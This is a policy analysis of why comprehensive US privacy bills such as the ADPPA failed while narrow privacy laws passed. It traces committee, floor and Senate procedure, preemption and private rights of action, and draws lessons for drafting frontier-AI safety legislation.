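# Comprehensive or Incremental Statutes for Emerging Technology: What the Failure of US Privacy Bills Teaches AI Legislation

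## What comprehensive and incremental statutes are, and how a federal bill becomes law

A comprehensive statute sets general rules for a whole subject, such as all consumer data or all uses of artificial intelligence, across all sectors. An incremental statute covers only one sector, harm or class of firm, and later laws may add to it. Federal privacy law in the United States is incremental. Since 1970 Congress has passed separate laws on credit reports, school records, health data, bank customers' data and children's data online, but no general consumer privacy law. Congress and the states now face a similar choice between the two approaches for AI.

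The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 makes the failure of US privacy bills hard to explain. On July 20, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to send it to the full House, with two California Democrats opposed, according to the committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022). Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* reports that it was the first comprehensive privacy bill to leave a House committee. The full House never voted on it, and Tech Policy Press' tracker entry *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* lists it as dead. In June 2026, Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* still called a federal privacy standard "long-elusive", and nearly two dozen states had their own laws.

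The ADPPA had almost no opposition in committee but never got a floor vote, while narrower privacy bills had been passing for fifty years. Its breadth may explain the difference. But broad bills tend to share other features, and the word "comprehensive" makes those features hard to distinguish from breadth.

### Three meanings of "comprehensive"

People who call a bill comprehensive may mean that it covers all sectors, addresses many subjects, or replaces state laws with a single national rule. A bill can do any one of these without the other two.

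Take coverage first. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act of 2021 would have put general duties on companies that collect personal data online, whatever their industry. It dealt with one subject, and it would have displaced no state law, according to the comparison of privacy bills in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). (The Congressional Research Service is Congress's own nonpartisan research office.)

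An omnibus bill combines many separate subjects. The usual example is government spending. Congress divides its annual spending decisions among 12 regular bills, but in recent practice it has often merged some or all of them into one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024) describes. The merged bill covers most of what the government does but sets no general rule for any of it.

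Federal law can displace state law even on a narrow subject. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists locomotive equipment, one kind of machine in one industry, among the fields that the Supreme Court considers so fully occupied by federal law that states may not add their own rules.

The ADPPA would have covered nearly all sectors and displaced most state privacy laws, but it dealt only with privacy, so it was not an omnibus bill. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published for comment in 2026, is nearly the reverse. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the draft has provisions on workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and layoffs, but that its safety rules apply only to the developers of the most powerful models.

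The lesson for AI legislators depends on why the ADPPA failed. If it failed because it covered every industry, a law aimed at a handful of AI companies avoids the problem. But if it failed because it would have displaced state law, a narrow AI bill that does the same may fail too.

### The stages a bill must clear

A federal bill must become law within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. Otherwise it lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

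Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker then refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate normally refers it to one committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the few that get attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) calls this the chief agenda-setting power in a committee. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda, without having to argue against it.

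If the chair wants to move the bill, the next formal step is a markup, the session at which committee members propose amendments and vote on whether to recommend the bill to the full chamber. A majority can stop the bill there but seldom does, because committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win. This makes the ADPPA's 53 to 2 committee vote somewhat less impressive. The bill's sponsors included both the committee's Democratic chair and its senior Republican, so the vote shows that the two had reached a deal their members could accept, but it is a poor guide to what the Speaker or the Senate wanted. After the vote, the committee still had to file its report. It did so on December 30, 2022, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), with only days of that Congress left.

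A reported bill goes onto a calendar, which is merely a list of bills eligible for a vote. Majority-party leaders decide which of them the House takes up, and they have two usual routes:

- Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates for 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments, and needs two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill.
- Under a "special rule", the Rules Committee writes terms of debate for that one bill, and a simple majority suffices. The majority party holds nine of the committee's 13 seats, so it rarely acts against the leadership.

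If the whole House had voted in the same proportions as the committee, the ADPPA would easily have won a two-thirds majority. But House leaders can decline to schedule a vote, and the ADPPA did not get past this stage.

The Senate gives opponents of a bill more ways to block it. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, but a single objection defeats the request. A senator who warns the leader of an objection in advance is said to place a "hold" on the bill. The leader can instead make a motion to proceed, but senators can debate both that motion and the bill itself without limit. Using unlimited debate to prevent a vote is called a filibuster. To end one, at least 16 senators sign a motion for "cloture", and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree, usually 60 senators, the Senate can continue consideration for at most 30 more hours,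 and then a simple majority can pass the bill.

In practice, 41 senators can block most legislation. Even a smaller group can make a bill take up more floor time, because the leadership may have to go through cloture once to take up the bill and again to bring it to a final vote. A bill with 60 supporters can still lose its floor time to one the majority leader cares about more.

Sponsors have ways around the threshold. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes, need only 51 votes, though their contents are strictly limited (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). Senators can also usually offer amendments on unrelated subjects, which House rules normally forbid, so sponsors of difficult measures have a reason to attach their proposals to a larger bill that is already moving. The best candidates are must-pass bills, which Congress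 feels obliged to enact, such as the annual defense authorization.

Democrats will still fall short of the threshold in January 2027, when they take over the Senate with 56 seats. A simple majority could end the filibuster by setting a new precedent, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a party divided over whether to try. On December 1, 2026, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over a challenger who wanted to end the filibuster, and Schumer has committed to neither side. A smaller proposal from the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Steve Daines would let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. That could help a measure like the ADPPA a good deal, but Mesa reports that the change needs 67 votes.

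Once one chamber has passed a bill, the other must pass the identical text. Its committee chairs and leaders have the same power not to act on the bill. If the second chamber amends it, the two chambers either trade versions or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which may need cloture again in the Senate.

The president then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and Congress rarely manages it. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates that next year's Democratic majorities would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

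### Preemption and the right to sue

The ADPPA tried to settle whether federal law should displace state law and whether individuals should be able to sue, two questions that had held up earlier privacy bills.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by including a preemption clause in a statute, or courts can infer preemption from the statute's structure and purpose. Adkins and colleagues point out that courts may infer preemption even when a statute has an express clause, so drafters do not fully control how much state law their bill removes. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules written by expert federal agencies. Opponents want states to be free to experiment, and they value state courts as a way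 to compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect.

How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on whether the statute is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. Under the Clean Water Act, states may set tougher water standards than the federal ones, and ChangeLab Solutions notes that they have. A ceiling forbids states to go further. The Control Our Data Act, a draft that House Republicans released in 2021, would have overridden state privacy laws, even those that gave consumers more protection. Congress can limit a ceiling with savings clauses, which name the state laws that survive. The ADPPA was a ceiling with sixteen categories of exception.

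A federal law can also displace only the state laws on subjects it regulates itself, an approach known as one-to-one preemption. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would instead have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

A private right of action allows an injured person to sue under a statute. Without one, enforcement is up to officials. Under the ADPPA, someone whose data a company had misused could have sued for damages in federal court, starting two years after enactment. They would first have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, or a state attorney general. Under the Control Our Data Act, only the FTC and state attorneys general could have brought the case.

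### Why AI safety laws single out a few developers

The narrowest AI safety laws in the United States apply to frontier models. The California and New York statutes, a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026, and the draft Great American AI Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations.

These laws address catastrophic risk, meaning certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from such models. It is hard to write a legal test for how dangerous a model is, so the laws use the amount of computing that went into training it as a rough substitute. A developer knows this amount before release, and few firms can pay for training on that scale. Because the threshold covers so few firms, the laws can reasonably require things that would burden a startup, such as a frontier framework,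 a published document explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Revenue tests narrow the group further. The federal draft exempts any developer with gross revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws use revenue only to decide which developers are "large" and carry the heavier duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum sets out.

The substitute's weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing, so a model below the threshold may eventually match the models the threshold was meant to cover.

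A law like this is fully incremental because it covers only one class of firm and one kind of harm. It leaves other problems, such as biased hiring tools or chatbots that harm children, to other laws.

### Five conditions for a durable requirement

A bill's passage does not by itself make anyone safer. A legal duty on AI developers is durable, as the term is used here, if it meets five conditions:

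1. **It is enacted.** The ADPPA failed here.
2. **It takes effect.** Legislatures often set a start date a year or more ahead, and they can postpone it before it arrives.
3. **It is enforced.** Someone needs the legal power to act on violations, and also the staff, the information and the will. The federal AI draft provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, but a fine deters only if officials are likely to impose it.
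4. **It is kept up to date.** A computing threshold ages quickly. The same draft would have a federal official recommend each year, from 2028, whether to change key definitions, and would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules.
5. **It survives a change of government.** A new majority can repeal a law, and a new administration can simply stop enforcing it. The 60-vote threshold gives some protection against repeal, since it obstructs those who would undo a statute as much as those who would pass one. It gives none against neglect.

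Sponsors can often meet the first condition by giving up some of another. A later start date may win over hesitant companies, and a weaker enforcer may win over their allies in Congress. A sunset clause, which Duke University (2022) describes as an automatic repeal of a section or of an entire law, lets opponents accept a provision for a few years that they would reject if it were permanent. Its effect depends largely on which part of the law expires. In the Great American AI Act draft, the preemption clause would expire after three years, and states could then regulate how companies develop AI models again.

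## How narrow privacy laws got through Congress

Narrow privacy bills have usually become law after a scandal or an official report drew attention to one misuse of data. Most covered a single kind of business, often one that a federal agency already supervised, so only one or two committees in each chamber had jurisdiction. Their sponsors could then add them to larger bills that Congress was going to pass anyway.

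Seven laws fit this pattern to different degrees:

| Law | Trigger | Vehicle | Who enforces it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | Unfair credit reports | Law on bank records | Mainly the FTC; consumers can sue | Overrode only inconsistent state laws at first |
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | Newspaper story on Robert Bork's video rentals | None | Customers, by suing | Floor |
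| HIPAA (1996), privacy rules | None | Health insurance law | Health department | Floor |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA (1998) | FTC survey of websites | Omnibus spending law | FTC and state attorneys general | Overrides inconsistent state laws |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999), privacy rules | Banks' sale of customer data | Law on bank mergers | Bank regulators, the FTC and others | Floor |
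| Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (2024) | Fear of China buying data | Foreign aid package | FTC | No preemption clause |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Fake nude images of schoolgirls | None | Federal prosecutors and the FTC | No preemption clause |

### Credit files, video rentals and bank records

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gave people rights over the files that credit bureaus keep on them. Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant who spent 17 years on the staff of a House subcommittee, calls it the first federal consumer privacy law. In *Is There Any Way Forward for Privacy Legislation in the United States?* (2025), he traces it to "overwhelming unfairness" in credit reporting. The banking committees handled the bill, which became law as part of a package that also covered bank records, foreign transactions and credit cards.

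The choice of regulator was less obvious. One House bill would have had the Federal Reserve write the rules. When asked for its views, the Federal Reserve (1970) replied that it had "virtually no contact" with credit reporting agencies. Congress gave most of the enforcement to the FTC.

The Video Privacy Protection Act is the clearest case of a law prompted by one event. In 1987, during Judge Robert Bork's Supreme Court confirmation process, a Washington weekly published a list of videos he had rented. The Senate rejected Bork for other reasons. The next year Congress barred video stores from disclosing rental records without the customer's written consent, with exceptions such as a court order. The bill passed easily, according to the National Research Council's *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007), and in Gellman's account members were afraid that someone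 would publish their own rentals. The Judiciary Committee had no regulator it could assign to enforce the law, so enforcement relies on lawsuits by customers. For years afterwards, Americans' video records had better legal protection than their medical records.

Medical records got federal protection through the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), a law written mainly for other purposes, such as helping workers keep health coverage when they changed jobs. Lawmakers could not agree on privacy rules, so the law gave Congress three years to pass a health privacy statute and directed the Department of Health and Human Services to issue rules if Congress did not. This let members vote for HIPAA without agreeing on what the privacy rules should be. Congress missed the deadline, and the department issued the rules that patients have today.

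COPPA, the children's privacy law, moved much faster. In June 1998 the FTC reported to Congress on a survey of about 1,400 websites. Of the children's sites, 89 percent collected personal information from children, and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. Senators introduced a bill the following month, and it became law in October as one title of an omnibus spending act. The law requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data, and it directed the FTC to write the rules.

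The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks, insurers and securities firms merge, which the industry had long wanted. That June, Minnesota's attorney general had sued U.S. Bancorp for selling customers' data to a telemarketer. Representatives Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Joe Barton, a Republican, worked together to add privacy protections to the bill. The final law requires banks to tell customers how they share data and to let them opt out of some sharing with outside companies. The National Research Council reports that only 2 or 3 percent of customers opted out.

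Gellman thinks that consumers would be better off without these provisions, because banks cite them when states propose something stronger. The industry barely objected to them in 1999. Cable companies had likewise accepted privacy rules in 1984 as a minor concession to get a larger cable bill that they badly wanted. Besides getting a privacy provision a floor vote, a larger bill can therefore give the regulated firms a reason to want the whole package to pass, although the firms then have some say over how burdensome the provision is.

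### The laws of 2024 and 2025

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act came from the two representatives who had led work on the ADPPA, the Democrat Frank Pallone and the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers. It forbids data brokers to sell or transfer Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. (Data brokers are firms that trade in information about people who are not their customers.)

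Pallone and McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill in early March 2024. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0, and the House passed it 414 to 0. House leaders then put it in a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, together with a bill to force the sale of TikTok. President Biden signed the package on April 24, about seven weeks after the bill was introduced.

The 2024 bill is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison with the ADPPA. The two bills had the same lead sponsors and went through the same committee with almost no opposition, less than two years apart. The 2024 bill reached the president in weeks, while the ADPPA never reached the House floor. But the bills differed in more than breadth. The 2024 bill did not displace state law or give anyone a right to sue, and it had a national-security argument that few members would want to vote against. Any of these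 differences could explain why the outcomes diverged.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent. In 2023, girls at high schools in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wrote a bill that made it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, whether real or AI-generated, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The sponsors got the bill into a spending deal in December 2024, but the deal collapsed. In 2025 the bill passed on its own, by unanimous consent in the Senate and by 409 to 2 in the House, after the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it. The FTC could enforce the removal requirement from May 2026.

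A companion bill would let victims of AI-generated intimate images sue the people responsible. It passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). It addresses the same images as the bill that became law, but relies on private lawsuits instead of prosecutors and the FTC. A single pair of bills is weak evidence that a right to sue makes a bill harder to pass, but that right also held up general privacy bills.

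### Why narrow laws still took years

The video and COPPA bills moved quickly, but Regan (1995) found in *Legislating Privacy* that the issues behind the major privacy bills Congress passed before 1992 had typically been on its agenda "for years, if not decades".

Regan, a political scientist, distinguishes a struggle over ideas from a struggle between interests. Privacy is popular as an idea, but it is so broad that lawmakers rarely legislate on it as a fundamental value. When a committee drafts specific rules, members weigh privacy against what the affected organizations stand to lose. Those organizations know the committees well and can say what they would lose under a rule, while the many people who would benefit are mostly not paying attention. Businesses and agencies usually argued that privacy rules were inefficient, and between 1974 and 1984 Congress passed seven bills that explicitly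 traded privacy against expected gains in efficiency. Members had little reason to hold out for more privacy protection, since Regan found that championing privacy won them few votes.

The credit reporting law includes this compromise in its statement of purpose. According to the U.S. Code, credit bureaus are to adopt reasonable procedures for meeting "the needs of commerce" in a way that is fair to the consumer.

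Regan's account makes the success of narrow bills somewhat surprising. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose scheme the National Research Council summarizes, sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A privacy law for one industry puts its costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits across the public. The firms have a strong reason to oppose it, and few members of the public have much reason to fight for it, so by this logic a narrow bill should be hard to pass.

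The triggers and vehicles help explain how such bills passed anyway. A scandal gets the public to pay attention for a few months, and a larger bill can compensate the affected firms. The firms' political strength also matters. Video stores in 1988 were much weaker opponents than banks in 1999, and they got a much stricter law.

### Narrow bills that failed

A breach notification law requires an organization to tell people when someone has improperly obtained their data. California enacted the first in 2002. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a data broker, disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained records on well over 100,000 people. In TeachPrivacy's *A Faustian Bargain*, the law professor Daniel Solove recalls being sure that a federal law would follow, because the issue was far easier than comprehensive privacy. Despite the scandal and the simple remedy, Congress never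 passed one. Every state now has its own law, and Alabama was the last to pass one, in 2018.

The duty was narrow, but it applied to many kinds of organizations, since retailers, banks, hospitals and universities all hold personal data. In 2006 three House committees, responsible for finance, commerce and the courts, each backed its own version. The House finally passed a breach bill in December 2009, but the Senate did not take it up. Meanwhile, states kept passing their own laws, so Congress increasingly had to consider which of them a federal bill would displace.

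In February 2009 Congress used that year's economic stimulus law to require health care providers and insurers to notify patients of breaches. The Department of Health and Human Services, which already enforced the HIPAA privacy rules, took charge of the requirement. The duty was much the same as in the general breach notification bills that failed, but it applied to only one sector, fell under an existing agency and was part of an urgent bill.

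The failure of the children's online safety bills fits the pattern less easily. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give social media platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. COPPA 2.0 would extend the 1998 law's protections to teenagers. The bills had most of the advantages of the narrow laws that passed. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked the company's research on teenagers in 2021, and bereaved parents lobbied for the bills in person. The bills mainly targeted a few companies, and the FTC was available to enforce them.

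In July 2024 the Senate passed the two bills as one, 91 to 3. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own versions in September, but House leaders never scheduled a vote, and the bills lapsed in January 2025. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the aim but had problems with the details. KOSA was far narrower than the ADPPA and had already passed the Senate, but it stalled at the same point the ADPPA had in 2022.

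### The children's package of 2026

House Republicans tried again in March 2026 with the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, which combined 12 smaller bills. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Separate parts covered online games, private messaging and AI chatbots. The committee approved it with only Republican votes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that Democrats objected that it would displace too many state laws without a strong enough federal standard to replace them.

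In June the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, and Pallone, its senior Democrat, agreed on a compromise. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes the main changes:

- They added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers.
- They turned the preemption clause into a floor, which leaves room for state laws with a duty of care.
- They dropped a requirement that platforms' policies take technical feasibility into account, as well as language on verifiable parental consent for safeguards and parental tools.
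- They dropped a statement that the bill did not require companies to weaken security tools such as encryption.

A House subcommittee approved a bill in December 2025 to make app stores tell apps a user's age group, but the committee left it out of the package. The KIDS Act contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care.

The House passed the compromise on June 29 under suspension of the rules, by 267 to 117, 11 votes more than it needed. Free-speech groups opposed the bill, and *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation post, called it a "disjointed package". The more serious opposition came from senators who wanted a stronger bill. A week before the House vote, Senator Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's lead Democratic sponsor, had declared the revised version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

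A Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee approved three other child-safety bills that day. Before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of each chamber consider the duty of care non-negotiable.

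By then the House deal was also weakening. On September 1 a House subcommittee advanced a separate Republican bill on parental consent, after its sponsor, Erin Houchin, removed a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Pallone complained that the text directly contradicted the KIDS Act (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

As of October 9 the two chambers had not agreed on a text. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one of them first. A narrower child-safety bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin may have a better chance. Mollenkamp reports that senators had put it into a package of amendments to the annual defense authorization. The bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse.

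In June the White House offered to support KOSA, federal age verification, and a bill against unauthorized digital replicas if Congress would block state AI laws. Stan (2026) describes the negotiations in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. If the bills had moved together, the children's bill would have depended on whether Congress should block state AI laws, one of the most contested questions in AI policy.

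### How much narrowness explains

Gellman attributes the pattern to the committee system. Banking committees wrote the credit and bank privacy laws, the Judiciary Committee wrote the video law, and Gellman thinks no committee can deal with privacy as a whole. The breach bills support this explanation, since the general version got caught between committees and the health version did not. The ADPPA fits it less well, since the Energy and Commerce Committee approved that bill.

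Narrowness seems to help mostly because a short bill on one industry can fit into a spending act, and an agency that already supervises the industry can enforce it. But a narrow bill can still run into the same disputes as broad ones. The KIDS Act got no Democratic votes in committee when it would have displaced many state laws. It became bipartisan after its sponsors turned the preemption clause into a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, and added privacy protections. Its dispute with KOSA is over how strict the duty should be, which has little to do with how many industries the law covers.

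Comparing the laws in the table with the failed general bills also creates a selection problem. Members of Congress have introduced a great many narrow privacy bills since 1970, and most of them failed unnoticed. General privacy bills are fewer, and their failures are well known. Seven successes over 55 years may therefore reflect the number of attempts as much as the odds of each one. The paired cases, particularly the two kinds of breach notification, are better evidence, and they suggest that covering one industry does improve a bill's chances. Covering few firms does not guarantee passage, however. KOSA is aimed at a few very large companies, and it has been stuck for years.

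## How the comprehensive privacy bills failed, 2019 to 2026

Congress has made four serious attempts at a general consumer privacy law since 2019, and none has reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The first, a pair of rival Senate bills, never got a committee vote. The ADPPA cleared its House committee in 2022, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi would not schedule a floor vote. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), failed in 2024 before the full committee voted. The SECURE Data Act had a subcommittee hearing in June 2026 and had gone no further by late September.

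Preemption and the right to sue came up every time. But different people stopped each bill, and they often wanted opposite things.

### The rival Senate bills of 2019

Congress began seriously considering general privacy legislation in 2018, after news that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data without their knowledge. In November 2019, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (COPRA). Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chair, circulated a staff draft a few days later.

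The two had a lot in common. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings Institution fellow who had led the Obama administration's work on a privacy bill, compared them in Brookings' *Game on* (2019). Both would have let people see, correct, delete and move their data, required consent for the use of sensitive data, and relied on the FTC for enforcement, with support from state attorneys general.

Wicker's draft and Cantwell's bill differed sharply on preemption and private suits. Wicker's draft would have displaced any state law related to data privacy or security, and it gave individuals no right to sue. Cantwell's bill would have left stricter state laws in place. It would have let people sue for $100 to $1,000 per violation per day, or for their actual losses if greater, according to the law blog Byte Back (2022). Companies could not have forced people into arbitration.

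At a committee hearing on December 4, all five witnesses supported a comprehensive federal law but disagreed about private suits, as Carson reported in *At Senate, consensus on federal law*.

Kerry had expected this. He sorted the issues in a privacy bill by how complex they were and how much people agreed about them, which gave four groups:

- Implementation issues are well understood and mostly agreed. Examples are the rights to see, correct and delete data.
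- Solvable issues are more complex, but people broadly agree on them. They include data security and which companies a law should cover.
- Hard issues are both complex and contested, because they affect how companies make money. Future of Privacy Forum's *Endgame Issues* lists limits on data processing, civil rights and algorithmic decision-making here.
- Endgame issues are easy to draft, since existing laws offer plenty of models, but they are highly contested. These are preemption and private suits.

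At a September 2019 event (Brookings, 2019), Kerry predicted that legislators would not settle the endgame issues until they had dealt with the hard and solvable ones. The reasoning is that members cannot judge how much state law to give up until they know what will replace it.

Kerry thought a law could pass in 2020, which a panelist called "ridiculously optimistic". An impeachment trial and then the pandemic took up much of Congress's time. The effort had stalled by the middle of 2020, according to Brookings' *Bridging the gaps* (2020), a report by Kerry and several colleagues. The report proposed that a federal law displace most general state privacy laws in exchange for strong protections and a limited right to sue.

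### What the ADPPA would have required

In early 2022 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, agreed on a privacy bill. Lima and Schaffer report in *Cantwell's elusive endorsement hinders data privacy talks* that Cantwell, who by then chaired the Commerce Committee, declined to take it up.

The ADPPA came out of separate talks among the "four corners", meaning the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. Three of them, Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers from the House and Wicker from the Senate, published a discussion draft on June 3. Cantwell did not join, so people called it a "three corners" bill.

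It followed the 2020 proposal fairly closely. Its most important rule, data minimization, allowed a company to collect, use or transfer only the data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide what the customer had asked for, or to serve one of 17 permitted purposes. Most state privacy laws instead let companies set their own limits by disclosing their purposes in a privacy policy.

The bill also had a civil rights section, which would have prohibited most companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics. Companies with the largest data holdings would have had to assess their algorithms for potential harms and send the results to the FTC.

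The ADPPA would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill had sixteen general categories of exception and also protected several state laws by name, including Illinois' law on biometric data and Californians' right to sue over data breaches.

The right to sue had many limits. Byte Back's analysis of the text that the committee approved lists the main ones:

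- Suits could go only to federal courts, which require proof of a concrete injury. That is often difficult in privacy cases.
- People could not sue over violations of the data minimization rule itself.
- They had to give the FTC and their state attorney general 60 days' notice before suing.
- Companies could require adults to accept arbitration and give up class actions.
- Some small businesses were exempt.

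Private suits would have begun about two and a half years after enactment. Section 403(a), as quoted by Byte Back, counts two years from the date the Act "takes effect", which would have been 180 days after enactment. The Congressional Research Service leaves out those 180 days and puts the starting date at two years after enactment.

The first version had set the delay at four years, and the committee reportedly shortened it to win over Cantwell. But the same set of changes allowed companies to make adults waive class actions. The first version had forbidden these waivers, and Cantwell strongly opposed them.

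### How the ADPPA stopped

Cantwell rejected the bill before the House committee voted on it. On June 22 she said that she was not close to supporting it and that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, would not bring it up, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* (2022). Schumer's office said only that he supported a bill agreed to by the chairs and ranking members of the House and Senate commerce committees (Communications Daily, 2022). Since Cantwell was one of those four, this in effect gave her a veto.

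Cantwell thought the ADPPA's enforcement was too weak and wanted limits on forced arbitration and a broader right to sue. Kerry thought the remaining differences were small, writing in Brookings' *Endgame On* (2022) that the ADPPA and a recent draft of Cantwell's bill were identical in important respects. He also warned that a House-passed bill had only a slim chance in the Senate without her.

The House committee went ahead anyway. At the July markup Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed changing the bill's preemption clause so that states could pass stronger privacy laws. Pallone replied that this would undo compromises in the bill and risk losing Republican support. The amendment failed by 8 votes to 48, according to The Nexus of Privacy's blog post *ADPPA Advances. But what about the elephant?* Eshoo and Nanette Barragán then cast the only two votes against the bill. Five other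 Californians voted for it, but one of them, Doris Matsui, said she would not support it on the House floor without changes.

The 53 to 2 vote thus understated the opposition in California, where the governor, the legislature and the state's privacy agency all objected to preemption. On July 19, the day before the vote, the speaker of the California State Assembly objected to both Cantwell's bill and the ADPPA in a letter to Pelosi, *Federal Preemption of California’s Landmark Privacy Law* (2022). A compromise between Cantwell and the House might therefore still have left California opposed.

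On August 25 a coalition of 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups asked Pelosi for a floor vote. Their letter, *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (Electronic Privacy Information Center [EPIC], 2022), argued that the bill contained civil rights protections, bias testing for algorithms and a private right of action that no state privacy law offered. The groups accepted preemption as a necessary compromise and feared that the bill's failure would hold up progress "for years to come".

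Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, sided with her state. Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022) reported on September 1 that she did not think the bill guaranteed the same protections as California law. She praised the committee's work and promised to look for a solution with Pallone, but would not hold a vote on the bill in its current form, according to IAPP's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. (The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

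Pallone had little to offer her. A federal minimum that states could exceed would have satisfied California, but he had already told Eshoo that it could lose him Republican support. The committee's bill let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law, although it was unclear whether Congress could give a state agency that power.

The last known appeal came on December 9, when 23 groups told Pelosi that that Congress was the best opportunity for the next few years, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Request to Advance H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). She did not schedule a vote, and the bill lapsed in January.

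### Whether the ADPPA deserved to fail

Some privacy advocates were glad that Pelosi blocked the bill. Californians for Consumer Privacy had backed the 2020 ballot measure that strengthened California's privacy law, and almost 9.4 million people voted for it. The group's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) called the bill a "Trojan horse" that would weaken existing rights, and asked instead for a federal floor that states could exceed.

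In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022), Ashkan Soltani, the head of California's privacy agency, said the federal bill lacked some protections that Californians had. They could opt out of programs that used AI to build profiles of them, and they could delete inferences about themselves, such as a guess from location data that they had visited an abortion clinic. Many Democrats were thinking about abortion because the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June. Critics also thought the bill made it too easy for police to demand data about state crimes.

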